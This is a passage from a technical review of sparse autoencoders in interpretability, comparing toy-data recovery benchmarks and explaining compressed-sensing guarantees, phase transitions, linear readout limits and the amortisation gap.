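The figure of 0.88 is also no longer the best. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes giving the benchmark to Claude, Anthropic's language model, with instructions to improve the scores. Claude ran experiments overnight and raised F1 to 0.95, then to 0.97 within another day with occasional hints. The direction score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The most original change was a second pass through the encoder. After the usual encoding, the SAE reconstructs the activation, encodes what the reconstruction missed, adds 30% of the result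 to its first estimate, and selects the largest latents again. Claude adapted this from a 2010 paper on sparse coding.

Another researcher, commenting on the post, had reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active latent whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. This switched off about a third of the active latents. The method corrects when latents fire without changing the learned directions, so much of the original shortfall in F1 must have come from faulty detection rather than missing features.

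### Better reconstruction through overlap

A *matching pursuit* autoencoder chooses latents using its decoder directions instead of a separate encoder. It finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has chosen k latents. Choosing latents one by one should help when directions overlap, because each choice takes account of the previous ones. On SynthSAEBench-16k, the matching pursuit autoencoder explained the most variance, but its directions and F1 were poor.

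Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the overlap by putting the same number of features in 256 to 1,536 dimensions, with fewer dimensions giving more overlap. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for the four types other than matching pursuit, as one would expect of a harder problem. For matching pursuit, explained variance rose while the direction score and F1 fell.

A calculation with random directions shows how this can happen. Suppose the dictionary has 4,096 directions unrelated to the planted ones. The closest of them to a given activation accounts for about 0.9% of its squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768, and 5% in 256. With fewer dimensions, some direction is always fairly close, by chance, to whatever part of the activation is still unexplained. A procedure that searches the whole dictionary again at every step can use these chance matches 25 times per sample. An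 ordinary encoder computes all latents at once and is worse at exploiting them.

Claude's new encoder showed the same weakness when Chanin ran it for more than three rounds of correction. Explained variance rose, but the latents no longer tracked the planted features well. Matching pursuit's failure is more informative than a low recovery percentage, because the experimenters changed one property of the data, saw the effect grow with it, and can name a mechanism that would operate in any crowded space. The failure also gives researchers a reason not to choose between encoders by reconstruction alone.

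### Why the percentages are not comparable

The three studies differ in nearly everything that affects a recovery score:

| | Conjecture | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 512 in 256 | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Latents per feature | 1 (also tried others) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Firing | correlated, unequal rates | independent, equal or unequal rates | correlated, hierarchical, unequal rates |
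| Main recovery score | average best cosine over features | share of features with a cosine above 0.8 | average cosine over matched pairs; F1 |
| Result | nearly all recovered | 0.1% to 99.9% | cosine 0.78, F1 0.88 |

The choice of score alone can change whether recovery looks successful. Chanin's oracle contains only the 4,096 most frequent of the 16,384 planted directions, yet it scores 1.0 under one-to-one matching. By contrast, only 25% of the planted features have a match with a cosine above 0.8. The average best cosine over all planted features, which Conjecture used, is about 0.35, because the 12,288 missing features match only by chance (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.13).

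Even on the same benchmark, SynthSAEBench, two teams ranked the types in opposite orders. Matryoshka came first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso but last among the four types Korznikov and colleagues trained, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at k = 20 and 0.38 at k = 100. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out, came first in Korznikov and colleagues' ranking, with 0.64 and 0.83.

Korznikov and colleagues report only that they kept the settings of their own experiment, where the dictionary had 3,200 latents. But 3,200 latents could not reach an average of 0.83 over all 16,384 features. Each latent would have to stand for about five features, and a direction midway between five perpendicular ones has a cosine of 0.45 with each. So either these dictionaries were wider or the average covers fewer features. Until that is clear, we can't tell whether the two teams disagree about Matryoshka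 autoencoders or only measured different things. Shi and colleagues note a similar problem in the theory of superposition, where results that seem to conflict often hold for different settings.

### Whether failure on a toy is a lower bound

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test for real models. They also argue that the bottleneck lies in "the SAE architectures and training dynamics themselves", since autoencoders make mistakes even on exactly linear features. Their argument responds to a common explanation for autoencoders' poor performance on language models, which is that the models' features may not be exactly linear.

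The benchmark shows that autoencoders can fail without any nonlinear features, so a failure on a language model is not by itself evidence against linearity. But it doesn't rule out nonlinearity as a partial cause of failures on language models. A language model could have some features that are hard to separate and others that are not single directions, and fixing the autoencoder would solve only the first problem.

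The lower-bound claim holds only if the generator is no harder than a language model, and linearity makes the generator easier in only one way. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 features, so someone applying the lower-bound rule would have rejected it. Yet it is one of the better types of sparse autoencoder on SynthSAEBench-16k, where the features are just as linear, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count it among the two best for language models.

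Korznikov and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty", since theirs leaves out correlations between features. Adding correlations may well make recovery harder. But their data are already harder than SynthSAEBench-16k in having more interference between features. With k active features in d dimensions, reading one feature along its own direction also picks up random noise from the others, of about √(k/d) times a typical feature's strength. This is 0.45 in their design (k = 20, d = 100) and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench-16k (k = 34, d = 768). In their design, 100 numbers may not even be enough to determine which 20 of 3,200 features are active.

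Language models may be easier or harder than this benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a space of 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would have nearest neighbours with cosines below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in their benchmark. By this measure, the benchmark is harder than a large modern model. But the noise in a reading also depends on how many features are active at once. With 6,000 dimensions, the noise reaches the benchmark's level of 0.21 when about 270 features are active, and nobody knows whether language models have more or fewer active at once. Both calculations assume random directions.

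The experimenters also made the task harder by using a narrow dictionary, with a quarter as many latents as features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that mixing several features in one latent then lowers the squared error, but they say methods should learn to recover features cleanly anyway.

Peng and colleagues give this hope some theoretical support. They prove that a dictionary with too few latents still approximately recovers the most prevalent features, even though it misses rare ones. Their theorem assumes that the dictionary can use as many active latents per sample as there are active features, that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that no two features always occur together. They extend the result, with an adjustment, to hierarchies in which a child feature is active only if its parent is.

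On the benchmark, though, width does make the learned directions somewhat less accurate. In a comment under the post about Claude, Chanin describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature values, which made detection perfect and left only the directions to be learned. The direction score was about 0.87. Improving the encoder is unlikely to raise it much further, and Chanin doubts that anything could without a new kind of reconstruction loss. The best autoencoder in the original study scored 0.78, which is 0.22 short of perfect. About 0.13 of that shortfall remains even with a perfect encoder, so the encoder is not responsible for all of it, and treating a perfect score as achievable would underrate the method.

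Changes that improve results on the benchmark have not yet been shown to improve results on language models. Chanin tried Claude's changes on language models and found that the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked best on the toy data. With a weaker correction, the effect was too small to distinguish from noise, and properly testing a single change can cost over $1,000 in computing. Chanin suspects that Claude partly adapted the autoencoder to the peculiarities of one generator, and planned to build a set of generators with different properties. Such a set would also make failures more informative. A method may fail on one generator because of a difficulty that language models don't present, but that explanation is less plausible if the method also fails when the overlap, firing rates and dictionary width change.

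## Reading sparse features when their directions are known

Even with a complete list of a language model's feature directions, a researcher would still have to work out which features went into each token's activation and how strongly, because the activation is a sum. In a = Wx, the researcher knows the activation a and the matrix of feature directions W, and wants the code x. With more features than dimensions, there are fewer equations than unknowns, and so infinitely many solutions. *Compressed sensing* is the field of mathematics that covers when sparsity is enough to identify the right solution and how to compute it.

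Much of the theory comes from signal processing, where the person trying to recover x often designs the measurements, and so knows W exactly and can even choose it at random. Interpretability researchers neither know W exactly nor get to choose it. Compressed sensing therefore covers only their best case, in which some method has already found every direction perfectly. Klindt and colleagues credit it with recovering a network's features "up to permutations", but its theorems assume that every column of W is already labelled, which fixes the order of the features. Recovery up to permutations belongs to the harder problem where the directions are unknown too, which has its own theorems.

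### When only one sparse code fits

The *spark* of W is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* that if the spark is above 2k, no two codes with at most k active features can produce the same activation.

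To prove this, suppose x and y each have at most k active features and Wx = Wy. Then W(x − y) = 0, and x − y has at most 2k nonzero entries. If x and y differed, at most 2k columns of W would be linearly dependent, which a spark above 2k rules out. The condition is also necessary. If some 2k columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes with the same activation.

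The three colour directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two of them are linearly independent and all three add up to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees unique codes only for k = 1. Codes with two colours were also readable, but only because amounts of colour are never negative, a restriction the theorem does not assume.

Random directions have a spark of d + 1, the largest possible value, so every code with up to d/2 active features is unique. In the toy data of Korznikov and colleagues, 100 exact numbers are therefore enough to determine which 20 of the 3,200 features are active. But finding those 20 by trial and error would mean checking about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

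Structured directions can have a much lower spark. Suppose a model stored "Paris" exactly midway between "France" and "capital city". Then "Paris" alone would give the same activation as "France" and "capital city" together at suitable strengths. These three directions lower the spark to 3 or less, so the theorem no longer applies to any k above 1, even if all the other directions are well separated.

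### A guarantee from pairwise overlap

Computing the spark also means searching through sets of columns. The coherence μ is easier to compute because it involves only pairs: it is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. The corresponding guarantee is

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Under this condition, the true code is the sparsest one that fits, and two practical methods find it exactly.

*Orthogonal matching pursuit* picks features one at a time, like the matching pursuit autoencoder, but after each pick it refits the strengths of all the features chosen so far. Suppose the strongest of the k active features has strength s. The reading along its direction is s plus interference from the k − 1 other active features, each contributing at most μs, so the reading is at least s(1 − (k − 1)μ). The reading for an inactive feature is only interference, at most kμs. The first pick is therefore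 an active feature if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder after the first pick is still a sum of the same k directions, so the argument repeats until the method has found them all.

*Basis pursuit* finds the code with the smallest L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, among all codes that fit the activation exactly. The L1 norm is convex, unlike the number of active features, so standard linear programming can minimize it. When the fit need not be exact, one can instead minimize the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. Apart from scaling, this is the loss of an L1 autoencoder whose decoder holds the true directions. But basis pursuit searches for the best code for each sample, while an autoencoder's encoder computes a code in a single pass and generally needs more dimensions to recover the correct one.

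The coherence can't be arbitrarily small. By the *Welch bound*, n directions in d dimensions always satisfy

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

which is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. The guarantee can therefore cover at most about √d/2 active features. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, study sets of directions with the smallest possible coherence. Random directions do considerably worse, because the coherence depends on the single closest pair, and 73,728 directions form 2.7 billion pairs.

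### Every code or most codes

The coherence guarantee is *worst-case*. It holds for every code with k active features, even one chosen so that all the interference adds up in the same direction. A *typical-case* guarantee allows rare exceptions and can cover far more active features.

Bruckstein and colleagues show the difference with 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The coherence of their matrix was 0.424, so the worst-case guarantee covers only one active feature. They then drew 100 random codes for each number of active features, k, and ran basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit on them. Both methods found the right code up to k = 26. For larger k, matching pursuit did somewhat better, but that advantage disappears if all active values are +1 or −1 instead of normally distributed.

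The gap also appears when the directions are not random. For a classic dictionary of d single spikes and d sine waves, coherence theory guarantees recovery of codes with fewer than about √d active entries, while in simulations basis pursuit typically succeeded with up to about d/4. For d = 1,024, these limits are 32 and 256.

The *restricted isometry property* gives a better worst-case guarantee by considering whole groups of columns instead of pairs. W has the property at level k with constant δ if, for every set of at most k columns, the singular values lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Mapping a code with at most k active features to its activation then multiplies the code's length by a factor in the same range. Bruckstein and colleagues report a theorem by Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao that if W has this property at level 2k with δ = 0.41, basis pursuit recovers every code with k active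 features, and small noise causes only small errors.

Random directions have this property with high probability once d exceeds some constant times k log(n/k). A coherence guarantee needs d to grow with the square of k, so it requires far more dimensions when k is large. The quantity k log(n/k) is about the amount of information needed to specify which k features are active, because there are roughly (n/k)ᵏ ways to choose k features out of n, ignoring smaller factors.

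But the constants in these proofs are pessimistic. Checking the property directly is infeasible for a dictionary learned from a language model, because it requires going through every set of 2k columns.

### Where recovery switches from failure to success

With random directions, typical-case results can be much more precise. As d grows, basis pursuit goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a narrow range, and theory predicts where this *phase transition* lies. For codes without negative values, which is what an autoencoder's latents produce, let r = k/n be the share of active features. Basis pursuit, restricted to nonnegative codes, then needs about this many dimensions:

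n × minₜ { r(1 + t²) + (1 − r)[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)] }

Here φ(t) is the standard normal density, Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and t ranges over all nonnegative values.

*Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2011) helps explain the formula by connecting it to a different task. In this task, we see each of the n feature values separately, with normal noise of variance one added. To reduce the noise, we subtract a threshold t from each value and replace negative results with zero. For a strongly active feature, the remaining error is the noise minus t, and its average square is 1 + t². For an inactive feature, the error is the amount by which the noise exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't, and its average square is the expression in square brackets. The formula is therefore n times the average squared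 error per feature at the best threshold. When fewer features are active, the threshold can be higher and this error is smaller.

Donoho and Tanner, in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, study the transition geometrically. In the colour example, codes with nonnegative amounts and a total of at most 1 form a tetrahedron with corners at black, pure red, pure green and pure blue. W flattens it into a triangle with black in the middle. The edge between red and green, which contains their two-colour mixtures, is still an edge of the triangle, and basis pursuit recovers those mixtures. The face that contains mixtures of all three colours fills the whole triangle, so its points coincide with points that have a smaller total, and basis pursuit returns the wrong code. With more features and dimensions, recovery similarly depends on how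 many faces with k corners are still faces after the projection. *Random linear systems with sparse solutions* (2016) adapts this counting to problems of finite size.

In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) prove a more general theorem that covers this case. The changes to the true code that keep it nonnegative and do not increase its total form a cone. The changes that leave the activation the same form a random subspace of dimension n − d. Basis pursuit fails if any nonzero change belongs to both. Two random subspaces of n-dimensional space normally meet only at the origin if their dimensions add up to less than n, and Amelunxen and colleagues prove that a cone behaves in nearly the same way, given a suitable definition of its dimension. For nonnegative codes, the formula gives that dimension with a small error. So basis pursuit succeeds if the formula's value plus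 n − d is less than n, which means that d must exceed that value.

In their experiments with 100 unknowns and signed values, the predicted curve nearly coincided with the line of 50% success. Their proven margin of error is much wider. Guaranteeing 99% success with 3,200 features would require about 390 more dimensions than the formula predicts. For data of the size that interpretability researchers use, the formula is therefore accurate but does not guarantee success.

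Knowing that values can't be negative also helps. For signed codes, the expression in square brackets doubles, because noise can exceed the threshold on either side. With 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the transition is at about 39 active features for signed codes and 56 for nonnegative ones. The benefit is smaller for sparser codes. If 1% of features are active, signed codes need 6.1 dimensions per hundred features and nonnegative ones need 5.2.

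### Two toy datasets and a Gemma dictionary

The table applies both kinds of guarantee to the two toy datasets and to dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The true values of n and k are unknown for Gemma, so the table uses the number of latents for n and L0 for k.

| | Toy data of Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench-16k | Gemma-2-2B dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
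| Features (n) | 3,200 | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Dimensions (d) | 100 | 768 | 2,304 |
| Active features (k) | 20 | 34 | 80, 160 or 320 |
| Largest k under the coherence guarantee, best possible directions | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| Largest k under the coherence guarantee, random directions | 1 | at most 3 | about 4 |
| Dimensions needed at the phase transition | 117 | 250 | 660, 1,170 or 2,020 |
| Largest k at the phase transition | 16 | 140 | 380 |

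In all these cases, the number of dimensions needed is 15% to 22% above k ln(n/k), so this formula is a convenient rule of thumb.

The toy data of Korznikov and colleagues have 17 fewer dimensions than basis pursuit needs. In their 100 dimensions, it can typically recover about 16 active features, but only about 22% of samples have 16 or fewer. The limit is not strict, because the transition from success to failure is gradual in such a small space. Basis pursuit would still return a wrong code on most samples, even when given all 3,200 true directions.

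Yet the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of these directions when all features fired equally often. An autoencoder can find the directions without reading the codes exactly because it learns from a huge number of samples, and interference that ruins the reading of a single sample can average out over many.

A failure in this sense means the code is not exactly right, but it may still contain the strongest features. Other decoders may also do better than basis pursuit. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari calculated the gain from using the best possible rule for cleaning up values one at a time, instead of subtracting a fixed threshold. For signed codes with 1% of features active, this rule lowers the requirement from 6.1 dimensions per hundred features to 5.3. A decoder that used the distribution of feature strengths could improve on that.

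The toy data and the Gemma dictionaries both have 32 features or latents per dimension. At this ratio, the transition between reading features successfully and failing to read them comes when about 0.51% of features are active. In the toy data 0.63% are active, so reading fails. In the Gemma dictionaries the share is between 0.11% and 0.43%, which, taken at face value, puts them on the side where reading succeeds. To match the Gemma dictionaries' number of active features per dimension, the toy data would need between 3 and 14 active features instead of 20.

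SynthSAEBench-16k has three times as many dimensions as it needs for this kind of reading to succeed. Its correlations and hierarchy don't change this prediction, because the theorem holds for any fixed code as long as the directions are random. It doesn't matter which features tend to fire together, provided the generator chooses their directions independently of that. SynthSAEBench does so, except that it moves all the directions slightly apart. So when autoencoders detect features poorly on this benchmark, the reason is not a lack of information in the activations. The high scores of the supervised probes also suggested this for the common features.

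For Gemma, the coherence guarantee is hopeless. The Welch bound for 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions is

√(71,424/(2,304 × 73,727)) ≈ 0.0205

so even the best possible directions allow only k < (1 + 48.8)/2 = 24.9, or 24 active features. With random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.13, and the guarantee would cover about 4. The dictionaries use 80 to 320. The phase transition gives a much more favourable answer, since 2,304 dimensions are enough at all three levels, although at an L0 of 320 the margin is only about 12%.

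### Activations that are not exact sums

So far, every activation has been an exact sum of k directions. If an activation contains anything else, even a small amount can cause large errors in the recovered code. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) points out that this instability is unavoidable in general, but proves that recovery is stable if the code is sparse enough and the directions overlap little enough.

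For basis pursuit with a tolerance for error, the worst-case condition tightens to k < (1 + 1/μ)/4. If the extra part of the activation has length at most η, the recovered code x̂ then satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ 4η²/(1 − μ(4k − 1))

The fully trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85% of the variance in language model activations. If we count the missing 15% as noise, η is about 39% of the activation's length (√0.15). Even with the best possible directions for Gemma and only 10 active features, the bound allows an error of 4.5η, or 1.7 times the activation's length. The code is only about as long as the activation, so this bound is too loose to be useful.

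Finding the right set of active features is also hard because noise can hide a weak feature. In the same example, orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to find the right set only if η is less than 31% of the weakest active feature's strength. With 10 equally strong features, the missing 15% of variance amounts to about 120% of each feature's strength, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

These bounds assume noise in the most harmful direction, and typical noise should do much less damage. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari expect recovery to be stable against noise on the side of the phase transition where recovery succeeds. But stability only means that the recovered code is close to the true one, so it may still wrongly include some weak features and omit others.

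Some of the noise may come from the dictionary itself. Active features that have no latent add noise, and there are about nine of them per sample on SynthSAEBench-16k. In a language model, researchers could not easily distinguish them from other errors.

### What a language model would have to satisfy

Of these theorems, only the typical-case phase transition could plausibly apply to a language model with a hundred or more active features per token. The coherence guarantee covers at most 24 active features, and nobody can check whether the restricted isometry property holds. But the favourable result for Gemma depends on two substitutions and an assumption about geometry.

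L0 is a poor substitute for k because researchers choose it. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same Gemma activations with L0 set to five values between 80 and 320, which can't all be the true average number of active features. If that average were 500, basis pursuit would fail with 73,728 features, whichever L0 the researchers had chosen.

The number of latents is also a choice. If Gemma had a million features, the requirement at 160 active features would rise from about 1,170 to 1,800 dimensions, still below the 2,304 available. At 320 active features, it would rise from about 2,020 to 3,250, which is above that limit. The requirement depends on n mainly through a logarithm, so errors in n matter less than errors in k. Multiplying n by almost 14 raises the requirement by about 60%, while doubling k raises it by 75% to 80%.

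The directions must also behave like random ones, though they needn't be random. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) describes the same transitions for other kinds of matrices. But features that are active together may also have similar directions, which can make recovery fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 features about animals all lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, and that a text about a zoo activates 10 of them. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the formula gives a minimum of about 52 dimensions. Basis pursuit would probably fail to recover the animal features correctly even if every other feature had already been subtracted perfectly, and the other 2,264 dimensions would not help. Researchers can partly test for such crowding by measuring how strongly learned directions overlap and how often their latents are active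 together, but they cannot detect it from the numbers of features and dimensions alone.

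## What a one-layer encoder can read

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, while a sparse autoencoder's encoder applies the same matrix, bias and threshold every time. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that a linear map followed by a nonlinearity is less powerful than the algorithms of compressed sensing. The encoder may therefore be too simple to recover an activation's code even when the activation contains enough information to determine it.

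### Two features in one number

Shi and colleagues' example of two features stored in opposite directions shows what even a simple nonlinearity adds. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent on-or-off features, each on with probability p, and store only their difference, h = x₁ − x₂.

A linear readout of x₁ has the form αh + β. The covariance of x₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation between x₁ and h is ½ for every p. The best linear readout, p + h/2, therefore leaves half of the variance of x₁ unexplained. When features are rare and only x₂ is on, it returns about −½, although x₁ is 0.

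The readout ReLU(h) returns the right value unless both features are on, which happens with probability p². The unexplained share of the variance is p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p), or 5.3% at p = 0.05 and 1% at p = 0.01. The remaining error is unavoidable because h is zero both when the two features are on and when neither is. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model does not store a feature.

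### One linear map for every code

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out that linear representation does not guarantee *linear accessibility*, the property that a fixed linear map can read the features back. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for one linear map to read all n features to within an error ε, for every code with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

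About k² log n dimensions are enough. If the map reads each feature along its own direction, the k active features interfere by at most kμ, where μ is the coherence, so a coherence of ε/k keeps the interference within ε. Random directions have a coherence of about √((log n)/d), which gives d ≈ k² (log n)/ε², up to a constant.

The harder half of the result is that choosing a better linear map does not help much. A linear map may read a feature along a *probe direction* that differs from the feature's own direction. If "cat" and "happy" overlap, the probe for "cat" can be perpendicular to "happy". Garg and colleagues construct cases where a feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the feature's own direction, so a row of an autoencoder's encoder need not resemble the matching decoder column. But the n × n table of each probe's response to each feature has rank at most d. If d is too small,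 some probe must respond to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating k of these features together pushes the reading off by more than ε. The number of dimensions d must therefore be at least of order k² log(n/k)/log k.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change this order of growth. An increasing function never reverses the order of two linear readings, so if its output separates "on" from "off", a threshold on the linear reading would separate them too. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for on-or-off features with any increasing function. Basis pursuit, by contrast, needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions.

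*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with a million features, 100 of them active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000. The calculation sets the unknown constants in both formulas to one, so it shows how differently the requirements grow, but not whether a real model has enough dimensions.

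### Typical codes and the negative bias

The quadratic requirement comes from demanding success on every code. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask when the decoder of the Elhage toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), gives positive output for exactly the active features, both for every code and for typical codes.

One of their examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with a cosine of either 1/7 or −1/7 between any two. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and k of them are active. The reading of an inactive feature is a sum of k terms of ±1/7, and the reading of an active one is 1 plus k − 1 such terms. With three active features, inactive readings are at most 3/7 and active ones are at least 5/7, so a bias of −4/7 separates them on every code. With four, an inactive reading can be as high as 4/7 and an active one as low as 4/7, so no bias works for every code.

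Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the exact limit for any such *equiangular* set with more than d + 1 directions. The limit is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋, or about √d/2 when there are many more features than dimensions. For random directions, they guarantee success on every code only up to order √(d/log n). They also give an exact test for any dictionary, which requires only sorting each direction's overlaps with the others. Researchers could run this test on a learned dictionary, but not a test of the restricted isometry property.

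Yet in the same 25 dimensions, the paper shows a code with six active features that the decoder reads correctly with a bias of −6/7. Six features cause an error only if enough of their interference has the same sign. When features turn on independently, the interference mostly cancels, and the decoder can read typical codes with up to about d/log n active features. The theorem requires the feature directions to cover the space evenly and have low coherence.

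For unit-length directions and features that are each on with probability p, the bias in this theorem is

bᵢ = −½ − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

The sum cancels the average interference, and the −½ puts the threshold midway between off and on. The reading is now ½ plus noise for an active feature and −½ plus noise for an inactive one, and the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. The noise has a typical size of √(k/d). For all n readings to stay on the right side of the threshold, this must be smaller than ½ by a factor of about √(2 log n), so k can be at most about d/(8 log n).

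The restriction to on-or-off features matters because interference would hide a slightly active feature. If strengths ranged from ½ to 1, the threshold would have to be near ¼, which would halve the margin for interference and reduce the permitted number of active features by up to a factor of four. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) allows varying strengths but needs a known minimum strength to tell active features from inactive ones. Vompa proves that, for random directions and a fixed set of active features, even a plain linear readout needs only about k log n dimensions to succeed with high probability.

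| Decoder | Dimensions needed for every code | Dimensions needed for typical codes |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | about k², up to logarithms | about k log n |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU (on-or-off features) | about k², up to logarithms | about k log n |
| Basis pursuit | about k log(n/k) | about k log(n/k), with a small constant |

On typical codes, a one-layer encoder can handle fewer active features than basis pursuit, by a roughly constant factor that can still be large. One example has 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the Gemma dictionaries, with on-or-off features and normally distributed interference. With the best single threshold for all features, a one-layer encoder identifies the active features perfectly in half of all samples when about 50 are active. Basis pursuit reaches the same success rate when about 380 are active.

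However, reading every feature perfectly is a strict standard. For the size of SynthSAEBench-16k, the same calculation gives a limit of about 20 active features, and the benchmark has 34. With the threshold at ½, about 140 inactive features fire by mistake on each sample. Raising the threshold to ¾ by making the bias more negative reduces these false firings to about 3, but the encoder then misses about 4 of the 34 active features, which is a good trade here. This fits the high scores of the linear probes on that benchmark.

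In the denser toy data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, no threshold works well. Reducing false firings to 3 would require a threshold of about 1.4, which is above the strength of the features, and the encoder would then miss four fifths of the active features.

### The amortisation gap

An autoencoder learns one encoding rule and uses it for every sample, which statisticians call *amortised* inference. The *amortisation gap* is how much worse its codes are than the best codes that could be found by optimising each sample's code separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

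*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder cannot recover every code exactly if at least two features can be active at once and there are more features (n) than dimensions (d). Suppose features i and j are both active. The encoder's reading of i is a multiple of xᵢ plus a multiple of xⱼ, and it can match xᵢ both with and without j only if the multiple of xⱼ is zero. Since this holds for every pair, the n × n table of responses must be zero except on its diagonal, which gives it rank n. But the activation has only d dimensions, so the rank is at most d, which is less than n.

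The same argument covers TopK encoders, because the latents they keep are still linear readings. It doesn't determine how large the errors are or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues stress that their result is compatible with earlier theorems, which show that autoencoders succeed with high probability on random codes.

To measure the gap, they planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They compared four ways of finding the code:

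- an ordinary autoencoder;
- an autoencoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one extra layer, as its encoder;
- sparse coding, which learns a dictionary and optimises the code of each sample;
- an autoencoder whose encoder they replaced after training with per-sample optimisation on the learned dictionary.

The score is the average absolute correlation between the values of true features and those of the latents paired with them. When the researchers trained encoders on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher and per-sample optimisation did best. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding found codes over 10% better than the other three. The gap between the one-layer encoder and the MLPs was slightly wider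 in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, which again supplied the true codes.

These gaps are moderate, and the small dataset is a difficult case. About 19% of its features are active in each sample, and with two features per dimension, even basis pursuit starts to fail near that level. In the run where the methods learned everything, they had only 1,024 training samples. The features were also uncorrelated, and every sample had the same number of active ones.

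O'Neill and colleagues then trained three of the methods on activations from GPT-2 Small and had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each. They scored how well the descriptions predicted when a latent fires. The median F1 was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for the ordinary autoencoder and sparse coding. If more accurate inference explained the MLP's advantage, sparse coding should have shared it. They attribute sparse coding's low score to a poorly tuned implementation and have no explanation for the MLP's lead over the ordinary autoencoder.

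### A stronger encoder with the wrong directions

Better inference can't help much if the dictionary is wrong. In the experiment where the methods learned everything, per-sample optimisation on the autoencoder's dictionary gave codes no better than the original encoder's. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on data with 50 to 10,000 planted features. They left certain combinations of features out of training and tested on those, because an encoder can learn to detect a feature from others that usually occur with it, and then fail when those are absent.

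Barin-Pacela and colleagues computed the codes for each sample with FISTA, a fast algorithm for minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty. When FISTA used the true dictionary, its codes gave about 97% accuracy on a yes-or-no question about one feature, even on the new combinations and at every size. When it used an autoencoder's dictionary, it recovered the codes hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder did. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

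When FISTA was also used during training, it solved the problem only at small sizes. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once the training set reached 1,000 samples, while more data did not close the gap for autoencoders. With 10,000 features, the score fell to about 0.3.

Swapping the encoder after training can't show how much the encoder influenced the dictionary, though. O'Neill and colleagues found that training with an MLP encoder improved the learned directions by about 10%. Better inference seems to help once the dictionary is roughly right. It helped on SynthSAEBench, where the learned directions were already fairly accurate, but not in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, where the directions were badly wrong.

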